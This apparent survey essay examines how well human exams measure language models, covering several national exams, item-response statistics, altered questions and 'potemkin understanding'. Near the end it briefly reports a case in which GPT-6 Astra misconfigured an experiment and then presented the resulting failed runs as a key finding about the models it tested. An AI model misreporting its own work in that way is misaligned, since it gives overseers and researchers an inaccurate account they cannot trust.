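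Exams in languages with less text online can also reveal differences between models, but it is easy to mistake unfamiliar content for a language problem. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exam in history from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 96.6% and 96.2%, effectively a tie, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The other six models scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on Polish history than on world history. Since every question was in Polish, the language alone can't explain these gaps. Grok 4 came third overall but scored 91.7% on Polish history, behind GPT-5.4.

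*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models on the same 433 engineering questions in Persian and English to isolate the effect of language. No model's accuracy differed by more than 2.5 points between the two languages, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Each model got between 14% and 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, but these differences mostly cancelled out. All four were large models from 2025, so the result may not hold for smaller models or for languages with far less text than Persian. Godoy cites earlier work in which accuracy on educational tasks fell from 70.9% in English to 49.7% in Telugu.

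Long mathematical proofs used to separate even the best models. On the University of Tokyo's science mathematics paper, ChatGPT's score rose from 38 out of 120 in 2025 to full marks in 2026, according to Asia News Network. Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* describes how Huawei and Xiaohongshu reported full marks for their models at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. School-level proofs can therefore still identify weaker models, but they no longer do much to rank the strongest ones. Strong models also lose some marks for presentation. In the gaokao trial, Spark X2 got 15 out of 17 on the last mathematics problem, losing two marks for using university notation.

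Whether essay scores can tell models apart depends on what the markers reward. In the Polish study, seven of the eight models got almost full marks, and the eighth, GPT-4o, got 90.1%. Some topics called for an argument against a given claim, but models often agreed with it. Trzoss and colleagues found that the essays that agreed averaged 14.68 out of 15, compared with 14.69 for essays that took the expected side. A marking scheme this insensitive to the argument can't show which model argues better. In Kawaijuku's marking of world history, by contrast, Gemini got 80% and GPT-5.2 got 25%. The graders found that GPT-5.2's answers had the right facts but connected them poorly.

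Single questions can reveal more than essay totals. On one question in the 2024 Polish paper, six of the eight models scored zero on all three attempts. They tried to put historical sources in order by comparing what the sources described, when they needed to consider who had written them and in what circumstances. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided this mistake. Three failures on the same question show that a model fails it consistently, but they can't show how often the model would fail similar questions.

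One way around the ceiling is to place models on common ability scales instead of ranking them by their percentage on one test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does this for models from 2023 to 2026 and gives each estimate a margin of error. On the science scale, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is at −0.91 ± 0.10 and Qwen3.5-397B, from early 2026, is at 1.48 ± 0.15. GLM-4.5, from late 2025, is at 1.23 ± 0.14, so its range slightly overlaps Qwen's. Such a scale has no maximum score, but it still requires questions that the best models sometimes get wrong.

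### When a subject gap comes from the settings

A model's weak subject may simply be the one with the most pictures. In the Iranian study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.9% in computer engineering and 63.7% in electrical engineering, which looks like a weakness in circuits and electronics. But 61% of the electrical questions had a figure, compared with 23% of the computer ones. On electrical questions without figures, Claude scored 80.1%, and on those with figures it scored 53.1%. If electrical engineering had the same share of figures as computer engineering, its score would have been

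$$0.765 \times 80.1\% + 0.235 \times 53.1\% \approx 73.8\%$$

and most of the 13-point gap would have disappeared. After adjusting for figures across all four models, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad found no significant difference between the two fields. They also caution that scores for narrower subjects, with 19 to 50 questions each, are uncertain by roughly 10 to 15 points.

The gap between ChatGPT's English and mathematics scores on the November 2026 CSAT may have a similar cause. ChatGPT missed fourteen mathematics questions, but it answered only two of them incorrectly and marked the other twelve "unconfirmed". It was right on 94% of the 34 it answered. Jung doesn't report why it left the twelve unconfirmed, but the formulas in the PDF were hard to extract. By its own account, Claude received them as garbled text, turned the pages into images and used Python to check two answers. Perplexity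 left two questions blank because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph. ChatGPT's score therefore isn't good evidence that the underlying model is worse at mathematics, although ChatGPT was certainly less useful for this exam as the reporter used it.

In Jung's trial, Claude was a paid model and also had its effort set to "High". In the experiment by Pyeon and colleagues, changing the reasoning setting moved GPT-5's mathematics score by more than 17 points, and the highest setting used four to five times as many tokens. Grok 4, Qwen 3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 97 on the same exam. GPT-5 could therefore have finished ahead of them or well behind, depending on its reasoning setting, which a newspaper headline would probably leave out.

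Differences in length instructions can affect scores in ways that look like differences in knowledge. Kawaijuku's graders took marks off some answers for exceeding the limit, The Asia Business Daily reports. As a precaution, ナガセ says, when a question gave no character limit, the testers calculated one from the answer sheet at 30 characters per line. A model that wasn't given such a limit could lose marks in history, but not in multiple-choice physics, even if it knew as much history as a model that was.

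## Do models find the same questions hard as students do?

A three-hour chemistry exam covers only part of a two-year course, so examiners have to infer how well a student knows the rest. They can because a student who solves the hardest questions will usually solve the easy ones too, including easy ones that weren't on the paper. If a model's right answers are scattered across easy and hard questions, its total doesn't support the same inference, even if every question was new to the model and the marking was perfect.

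### The Rasch model

Item-response analysis describes students' results with a formula for the chance that a given candidate answers a given question correctly. The simplest version, the Rasch model, uses only the candidate's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta-b}}{1+e^{\theta-b}}$$

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A candidate with an ability of 1 has a chance of $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88%, on a question with a difficulty of −1. The table compares this candidate with one of much higher ability and one whose chances don't depend on difficulty.

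| Difficulty | Ability 1 | Ability 5 | Unaffected by difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (easy) | 88% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1 (medium) | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| 3 (hard) | 12% | 88% | 50% |

On an exam with ten questions of each kind, the candidate with an ability of 1 can expect 8.8 + 5 + 1.2 = 15 marks, and so can the candidate in the last column. But on an exam of thirty easy questions, the first candidate would get about 26 marks and the second would get 15.

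### GAOKAO-Eval

Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *GAOKAO-Eval*, tested whether models' gaokao results follow the Rasch pattern. They collected the June 2024 papers as soon as the exam ended and aimed to test only models released before it. Most were open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. The team also included GPT-4o, a closed model, for comparison, and WQX, a model it had trained on exam questions. Fifty-four experienced gaokao examiners marked the written answers without knowing that AI had produced them. At least three teachers reviewed each question, and the team used their average mark.

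The team also rated how hard each question was, combining experts' ratings with an Elo system, which is best known for ranking chess players. Judges compared questions in pairs, and the one they judged harder gained points. Language models made some of these judgments. The final ratings had a correlation of up to 0.94 with the experts' own.

The models' scores were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty ratings. For example, models did about as well on the last question of an exam paper as on the first, although the last was harder. They also did well on some questions and badly on others with about the same rating.

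When Lei and colleagues fitted a Rasch curve to the scores, it had an $R^2$ of −0.23. This statistic compares the curve's errors with those of a much cruder prediction, the average score:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the actual score on question $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the score the curve predicts, and $\bar{y}$ is the average actual score. A perfect fit gives 1, and predicting the average for every question gives 0. A value of −0.23 means the curve's total squared error was 23% larger than if the team had ignored difficulty and always predicted the average.

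The team then measured difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's o1 model used before answering. This raised $R^2$ from −0.22, one of two figures the paper gives for the original fit, to 0.10. The length of o1's reasoning therefore predicted the scores better than the original ratings did, but it explained only a tenth of the variation.

### Strange answers and uneven marks

Some of the answers would be strange coming from a student. One model used an argument about parallels to infer that two things were perpendicular. Another made mistakes in its working but reached the right answer. A third quoted a classical Chinese poem that doesn't exist, and a fourth copied a whole passage when asked for a short summary.

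Lei and colleagues report that such answers also made teachers disagree, but their statistic is poor evidence of this. They counted a score as inconsistent if it was more than one standard deviation from the average for that subject and model. The share of inconsistent scores was over 32% in many cases, and reached 41% in politics. But about 32% of any normally distributed set of scores lies that far from its average, however closely the markers agree. The measure can also miss severe disagreement. If half the teachers gave an answer 0 and half gave it 10, the average and the standard deviation would both be 5, so no score would count as inconsistent.

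The models' marks in biology and history give a clearer picture of how unlike students they could be:

| Model | Biology, multiple choice (36) | Biology, written (54) | History, multiple choice (48) | History, written (52) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 35 | 44 | 44 |
| GLM4-9B | 36 | 31 | 48 | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 6 | 40 | 12 | 42 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 18 | 31 | 48 | 0 |

Yi got full marks on multiple-choice history but zero on the written questions, which a student would be very unlikely to do. Mixtral had the best written biology mark of all the models but scored no better than guessing on multiple choice. This may be partly because the team gave the models no instructions beyond the exam text, so some may have answered in the wrong form. On the study's other set of papers, Yi got 33 out of 52 for written history, and Mixtral got 36 out of 48 on the multiple-choice questions.

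### How strong is the evidence?

GAOKAO-Eval's biggest weakness is that it compares models with a theoretical curve instead of real candidates. A multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong, so even a student who followed the Rasch formula exactly wouldn't fit the curve closely. For the candidate with an ability of 1 on the thirty-question exam, $R^2$ would be only about 0.39. That student would also get some questions of medium difficulty right and others wrong, which looks like the uneven performance GAOKAO-Eval found in models.

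A Rasch curve also has a fixed steepness, so it will fit badly if the difficulty ratings are on the wrong scale. Lei and colleagues don't explain how they converted Elo ratings to the Rasch scale. The weak correlations between difficulty and score are better evidence than the negative $R^2$, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale.

Errors in the ratings would weaken the correlations too, and language models are poor at estimating what students find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams, with the correct answers supplied. The average rank correlation with students' results was 0.28. GPT-5's correlation was 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports correlations close to zero when models predicted what percentage of students would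 answer correctly.

Li and colleagues found little sign that models rate questions as hard because they would get them wrong themselves. A model rated a question it had missed as harder than one it had answered correctly only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model judges in GAOKAO-Eval therefore probably added noise rather than making the difficulty ratings match the scores unusually well, although their high agreement with experts suggests that the noise was limited.

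A very able candidate also has a nearly flat curve. The candidate with an ability of 5 would lose only about 1.4 marks on the thirty-question exam, too few to show any pattern. This could explain the results in English, where GPT-4o scored 141.5 out of 150, but not those in mathematics or physics, where it scored 73 out of 150 and 36 out of 110 on the same set of papers. It lost enough marks in those two subjects to show a pattern of getting easy questions right and hard ones wrong, if there was one.

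GAOKAO-Eval is therefore reasonable evidence that the performance of models from the first half of 2024 didn't closely match teachers' judgments of difficulty. It can't show that students' performance matches those judgments more closely. The models are also old, and later ones lose far fewer marks on the gaokao.

### Comparing models with real students

Li and colleagues also had the 21 models answer the questions, and used a Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for them. They compared these estimates with students' results on the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT. The table also shows how many questions more than 90% of the models answered correctly, first among all the questions and then among the third that students found hardest. The last column shows how many questions most models got wrong among the third that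 students found easiest.

| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation with students | Nearly all models right, all questions | Nearly all models right, hardest third | Most models wrong, easiest third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
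| SAT Math | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The SAT Math questions that students found hardest were clearly harder for models as well. Models got 55% of the whole exam right, but only 32% of the hardest third. In medicine, the two shares are close, as they would be for nearly all models if what students find hard were unrelated to what models find hard. One reason may be that a model trained on a huge amount of medical text can answer questions about rare diseases that medical students struggle to remember.

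The correlations probably understate the match, because so many questions were easy for almost every model. When nearly all models answer correctly, nobody can reliably estimate which questions are harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) makes the same point about using models in place of students. The SAT results are also coarse because the questions are labeled only easy, medium or hard.

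The last column conflicts with GAOKAO-Eval's suggestion that models solve hard questions but struggle with simple ones. There were hardly any questions that students found easy and most of the models got wrong, even though the group included weak models such as Llama2-7B, which got 23% on SAT Math. Both findings could be true if each model misses a few easy questions, but not the same ones. A user who relies on a single model would still run into its mistakes.

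### Which wrong answers do models choose?

Models can also differ from students in how strongly they favor an answer and in which wrong options they favor. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, measured both in 18 open models, using 549 questions in reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American schoolchildren and 504 from Cambridge reading tests. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave each of the four options with the share of students who picked that option. These probabilities provide more information than a count of right answers, because a model may answer two questions correctly but give the right option a lower probability on one of them.

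Models and students matched best on the easiest level of Cambridge reading, where correlations between a model's probability for the right answer and the share of students who chose it ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most correlations in the other sets were weaker, and on some fourth-grade history questions they were negative, which means that models tended to assign a higher probability to the right answer on questions that more students got wrong. The models' results were much more like each other's than like the students'.

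The models were also bad at predicting which wrong options students would pick. Only a few large models did better than a simple rule that gives every wrong option the same probability, and only on the easiest Cambridge set. A teacher can often tell what a student misunderstood when the student picks a popular wrong option, but a model picking the same option is weaker evidence of that misunderstanding.

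These results come from open models that had to answer with a letter straight away. Models that reason first might show a different pattern. The history and economics questions also had more pictures, which the models received as text descriptions. This may partly explain why the models' pattern of difficulty looked more like the students' in reading.

### Evidence from the ENEM

Brazil's ENEM is especially useful for this comparison because the government publishes every candidate's answers, without names. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* used them to see whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Brazilian model MariTalk answered like any social group in 2022. For each candidate, the researchers calculated the average probability that a model would give the same answers. The candidate's accuracy alone explained about 89% of the variation in this probability for GPT-3.5, and adding social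 background explained no more. The models resembled richer students mainly because both got more questions right. The researchers concluded that the models' outputs "represent no group of humans".

That measure combines right and wrong answers, so a high overlap can simply mean that a model and a student both did well. It doesn't show whether they made the same mistakes.

The ENEM's own scoring method is more informative because it takes account of which questions a candidate got right. It extends the Rasch formula:

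$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Suppose that a candidate with an ability of −1 faces a question with a difficulty of 3, and that $a$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.2. The formula gives a 21.4% chance of a right answer, nearly all of it from guessing. A right answer to such a question therefore does little to raise the score of someone who has missed the easy ones.

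Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, applied the official settings to ten models. DeepSeek R1 answered 135 of 179 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 134, but GPT-4o's estimated ability was higher, at 1.73 compared with 1.27. On the ENEM's scale, where a standard deviation is 100 points, GPT-4o would be about 46 points ahead.

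This looks like a sign that models' totals mean less than students' totals, but students with equal totals get different scores too. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) reports that the share of correct answers explains 88% of the variation in candidates' ENEM scores. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of roughly

$$100\sqrt{1-0.88} \approx 35 \text{ points}$$

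so a gap of 46 points between two students with the same total would not be unusual. The comparison between the models also pools four subject areas that the ENEM scores separately. GPT-4o lost most of its marks in mathematics, where it got only 30% right, while R1's errors were spread more evenly.

Scores within one area avoid the pooling problem. The OpenAI models o1 and o3-mini each got 97.8% in Human Sciences, or 44 of 45 questions. Their estimated abilities in that area were 1.96 and 2.46, a gap of about 50 ENEM points that depends on which question each model missed. Near the top of the scale, a single mistake affects the ENEM score too much for it to show much about a model.

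Models and students sometimes agree on which subjects are hardest. Taschetto and Fileto found that mathematics was the hardest area for both and Human Sciences the easiest. This is compatible with the weak correlations in the other studies, because two groups can both find mathematics hard but struggle with different mathematics questions. The Vietnamese exams discussed earlier showed almost no agreement, even at the level of whole subjects.

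### Difficulty changes with language

A question's difficulty for models can also change with the language it is asked in. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard the same MMLU questions are for models in different languages. After a correction for the overall difference between the languages, 21% of the questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili were significantly easier or harder than in English. The average shift in difficulty was 1.05 in Spanish and 2.67 in Swahili. In the Rasch formula, making a question harder by 1.05 would cut a 50% chance of a right answer to about 26%.

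Some of these shifts may come from bad translations, which can make a question harder for anyone. But the finding fits the Iranian study, in which models often got a question right in one language and wrong in the other. A model that can answer the easy questions in English may therefore miss some of them in Swahili, and an overall score won't show which ones.

High model scores limit all these comparisons. On the 2024 ENEM, all twenty models Godoy tested beat the student average in three of the four areas. O3 got every Languages question right, so its answers can't show which of those questions are harder for it.

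## Is exam accuracy evidence of understanding?

If a model gets full marks, there are no mistakes to study, so evidence of understanding has to come from its right answers or from another kind of test. Whether right answers are enough depends on what "understanding" means, and people who argue about it often define the word differently.

Understanding the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of carrying on with something because of what you have already spent on it, can mean three things. It can mean reliably answering exam questions about the fallacy and the rest of the psychology syllabus. It could also mean using the idea in an unfamiliar form, such as spotting it in a stranger's account of a failing business or rewriting the account to remove the fallacy. The third sense is understanding it as a person does, where the answer comes from knowing what wasted money is and why people hate to admit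 wasting it.

| Sense of understanding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable answers across a syllabus | High scores on fresh papers that cover the whole course | Low scores on new questions of the usual types |
| Use in unfamiliar forms | Steady accuracy when the question changes but needs the same knowledge | Large falls that a well-prepared person would not show |
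| Human-like inner grasp | Errors like people's, and similar processes inside the model | Mixtures of right and wrong answers that no person would give |

Exam scores bear most directly on the first sense. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) criticize exam benchmarks sharply, but they still expect a model that scores 95% on a random sample of AP questions to score about 95% on another sample. They object to generalizing from AP questions to everything else people do with the same concepts.

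### The dispute over GPT-4

OpenAI's launch claim of "human-level performance", which Martínez quotes, was broadly fair as a description of GPT-4's exam marks, whatever its correct percentile on the bar exam. The claim came with a warning about real-world use, so OpenAI was not saying that human-level marks meant human-level ability. But a reader who knows what a person needs to pass the bar exam will probably infer that ability anyway.

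Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that inference in AI Snake Oil. They argued that memorization is a matter of degree. A model that has never seen a particular exam question has still seen many like it, so it can succeed with shallower reasoning than a person would need. People later use their deeper reasoning at work, for example when a court decision changes the law, and a model without it may do poorly in such cases. Narayanan and Kapoor added that professional exams, especially the bar exam, overweight subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at. They also argued that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's real tasks.

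The claim about shallow reasoning needed more support. One example given for it was a business-school exam question that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had altered in ways that wouldn't fool a person. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 got the altered question wrong, but a reader replied that GPT-4 had answered it correctly every time in a brief trial. The claim also becomes impossible to test if critics can attribute every success to something similar in the training data, because then no exam result could count in the model's favor. Testing it requires varying how far questions are from familiar ones and measuring how accuracy changes.

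Narayanan and Kapoor's point about work holds even if this reply is correct. A model that reasoned exactly like a student would still have shown its ability only on exam questions, and exams leave out most of a lawyer's job. They wanted researchers to measure how well models do professionals' real tasks, and to study professionals who use AI.

Others hold that answering enough varied, unseen questions correctly is all there is to understanding. Teachers can't directly observe what goes on in a student's mind either. Supporters of this view can cite results such as Taylor Webb's finding that GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* quotes Webb's view that analogy is central to human reasoning.

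One objection is that identical marks can justify different conclusions. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who brings the answers into the exam room. The candidate may get every question right, but nobody would conclude anything about their knowledge from the marks. Defenders of the view can reply that this candidate would fail on new questions, which is why the view requires varied, unseen ones.

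Mancoridis and colleagues are closer to this view than their criticism suggests. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). For the concept of a haiku, $f$ would label each poem as a haiku or not. If $f^*$ is the correct labeling, a model understands the concept when

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every relevant } x$$

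This definition concerns only what the model gets right, not how it reaches its answers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many and what kinds of questions an evaluator needs to ask.

Someone who cares about the third sense of understanding won't accept the definition, because two systems could give the same answers for different reasons. Exam scores can't settle what those reasons are, but evidence from inside the model can help. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, rather than a reliable general method or pure memory. But *None of the Others* also notes that people match patterns when they reason, so finding rules of thumb in a model doesn't by itself make it unlike a person.

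### Taking away the right answer

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested the second sense of understanding by replacing the correct answer in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. For example, a question might ask which gas plants take in for photosynthesis and offer carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. In the altered version, "None of the other answers" replaces carbon dioxide. The facts needed are nearly the same, but the model can no longer pick the words that usually go with photosynthesis and has to reject the other three gases instead.

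The study used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions in university-entry subjects from UNED, a Spanish university. UNED had never published its questions, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. The models received no solved examples. The table shows six of the sixteen models.

| Model | UNED (Spanish), original | UNED (Spanish), altered | MMLU (English), original | MMLU (English), altered |
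| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 10% | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85% | 65% | 81% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 69% | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 62% | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 77% | 65% | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 93% | 79% | 89% | 65% |

All sixteen models did worse on the altered questions, losing on average 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU in English and 50% on the UNED questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4 Turbo by five points on the original MMLU questions but lost to it by eleven on the altered ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on memory and remained "far from true reasoning".

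That conclusion is too strong, because the alteration also tests whether a model will choose "none of the others". GPT-3.5 scored 10%, far below the 25% to 33% expected from guessing, so it was avoiding that option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because exam setters often include the option but seldom make it the right answer. A model that had learned this pattern could still choose the most plausible gas listed, even if it had also learned that plants don't take in helium.

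Every altered question has the same right answer, "None of the other answers", so a program that always chose that option would score 100% without knowing anything. Mixing in questions where that option was wrong would have exposed both this habit and the opposite one.

The altered questions are also harder for anyone with partial knowledge, because recognizing one right answer can be easier than rejecting every wrong one. If a candidate can confidently reject each wrong option with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting all three is $r^3$, which is 73% when $r$ is 0.9 and 51% when $r$ is 0.8. Well-prepared students might therefore lose marks too, but Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that their study has no human results for comparison.

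They also checked whether scores fell further on questions the models might have memorized. The average drop was larger on MMLU, which is public, than on the UNED questions, and this fits that idea. They report that scores also fell further on original questions than on translations, which would fit too, but their averages show the reverse. On MMLU, the drop was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the UNED questions it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to support either conclusion.

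o3-mini had the highest accuracy on the ordinary questions, and it also scored higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on the altered ones, in both languages and on both sets. But one of the study's main claims is that the best models on ordinary questions may not reason best, because DeepSeek's accuracy dropped the least. DeepSeek's smallest drop was from 60% to 54% on the English UNED questions, where its starting score was oddly low: it got 77% on the same questions in Spanish. A model's score on the altered questions is better evidence of what it can do than the size of its drop.

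### Other ways to change a question

Shuffling the options is a smaller change. Someone who knows the answer should pick it whether it is labelled A or C, so if a model chooses a different answer after a shuffle, at least one of its choices didn't depend on the content alone. An evaluator can require the right answer under several orders. A blind guesser with four options would pass two independent shuffles one time in sixteen, instead of one in four for a single question. Bean and colleagues list reordered input among the known sensitivities of language models and recommend building such variations into benchmarks. Exams for people rarely include these variations because asking a student the same question in several forms would waste time.

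Evaluators can also remove the question and leave only the options. Aristo did somewhat better than guessing when trained on the options alone, and the model in the small Korean literature trial could still answer questions without the passages. Such results show that an item contains clues to its answer or that the model was exposed to it before, but not that the model ignores the question or passage when given it.

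In at least some tests, adding material to questions lowers a model's accuracy more than removing it does. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in which adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did. Someone who understands a problem should see which details matter, so this drop is better evidence of a gap in understanding than one caused by harder arithmetic. But irrelevant details distract pupils too, so a fair comparison would give both versions to people.

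### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues began by asking why a short exam works for people. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the usual pattern is five, seven, five) will define it wrongly, reject real haikus and write bad ones. One well-chosen question reveals the mistake because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. If $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, a set $S$ is a keystone when, for every $f$ in $F_h$,

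$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

If a model's interpretations lie outside $F_h$, it could answer every keystone question correctly but misuse the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

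They argue that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. But under their formal result, an exam would still work if models had many misunderstandings that people don't have, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer. The weak match between what models and students find hard, described in the previous section, is therefore a reason to suspect that exam scores are invalid, but not proof.

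To look for potemkins, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also judge if an example was genuine, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The literary examples included recent entries in poetry competitions. For the psychology questions, behavioral scientists labeled posts from a Reddit forum.

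The study's main results are "potemkin rates". For the task of judging examples, the team doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The reported rate of 0.55 means that models were wrong 27.5% of the time, not 55%. The table converts the rates to plain accuracy. Its last column comes from a related test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a separate conversation.

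| Model | Judged examples correctly | Wrote a correct example | Edited correctly | Contradicted its own example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 77% | 71% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 61% | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 62% | 64% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 59% | 57% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 62% | 65% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 57% | 64% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 67% | 38% | 48% | 7% |

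Even in plain accuracy, the drop from 94% is large. A teacher would worry about a student who could define a sonnet but failed two out of five attempts to write or correct one. The differences between models are less certain, because each model wrote only about 32 examples and its score for writing them could be off by about 17 points either way.

The study is weaker evidence about exams than its title suggests. It used a single definition to test understanding of each concept, and people can recite definitions they don't understand. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a student might state the quadratic formula correctly without being able to use it. AP exams ask candidates to apply concepts as well as define them, so passing one already requires some of the skills that the models lacked in this study. The team also didn't give people the same tasks. They offer examples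 of failures that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but without human scores, it is unclear how much of the gap is specific to models.

They did try harder keystones, which required several correct judgments as well as the definition, and found only modest improvement. But they judged success by ten further questions about the same concept. If a model has to get all ten right and independently answers each correctly with probability $p$, its chance of passing is $p^{10}$, which is about 60% when $p$ is 95% and about 4% when $p$ is 73%. So a model could improve a good deal on single questions and still fail the set of ten most of the time.

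Their other test starts from MMLU questions, which are closer to an exam. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then mark the answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers on purpose, to check that it wasn't approving everything. In one case, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It answered that they were third cousins, which is right because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but then marked that answer wrong.

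Across all the models, the marking conflicted with the intended verdict about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum for misunderstanding, since a model that agrees with its own mistake escapes notice. A model that was right 81% of the time at each of the two steps, with independent errors, would produce the same figure:

$$2 \times 0.81 \times 0.19 \approx 0.31$$

So the result is consistent with a model that usually applies a concept correctly but often makes mistakes. That would be poor understanding in the second sense, but more than the mere appearance of understanding.

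### Do newer models still fail?

The newest models in both studies date from around the start of 2025, and the results suggest that some failures were already diminishing. On the altered Spanish questions, accuracy rose from 10% for GPT-3.5 to 65% for GPT-4 Turbo and 79% for o3-mini. The two models that Sánchez Salido and colleagues class as reasoning models lost the least accuracy, though the researchers caution that the other models' results might have changed if they had been allowed to reason step by step. GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

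Reasoning didn't help on every task, and a model that was consistent about a concept in one kind of task could still be inconsistent in another. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted its own examples, but it tied for worst at editing. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted its own examples only 1.5% of the time, but its marking of MMLU-style answers conflicted with the intended verdict 33% of the time.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that current models still fall well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give an example from a test at the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then reported those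 failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. GPT-6 Astra could presumably explain on an exam how a faulty setup can ruin an experiment, but it failed to apply that knowledge to its own work. This is the gap Mancoridis and colleagues were looking for, though it is only one case, and human researchers make such mistakes too.

### Agreement between exam benchmarks

If different tests of the same ability rank models alike, that is some evidence that they measure something real. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, checked this with published scores on 37 benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation $r_s$ between the two rankings and converted it to a distance,

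$$d = \sqrt{2(1 - r_s)}$$

which is 0 for identical rankings and about 1.4 for unrelated ones. They then grouped the benchmarks that were close together.

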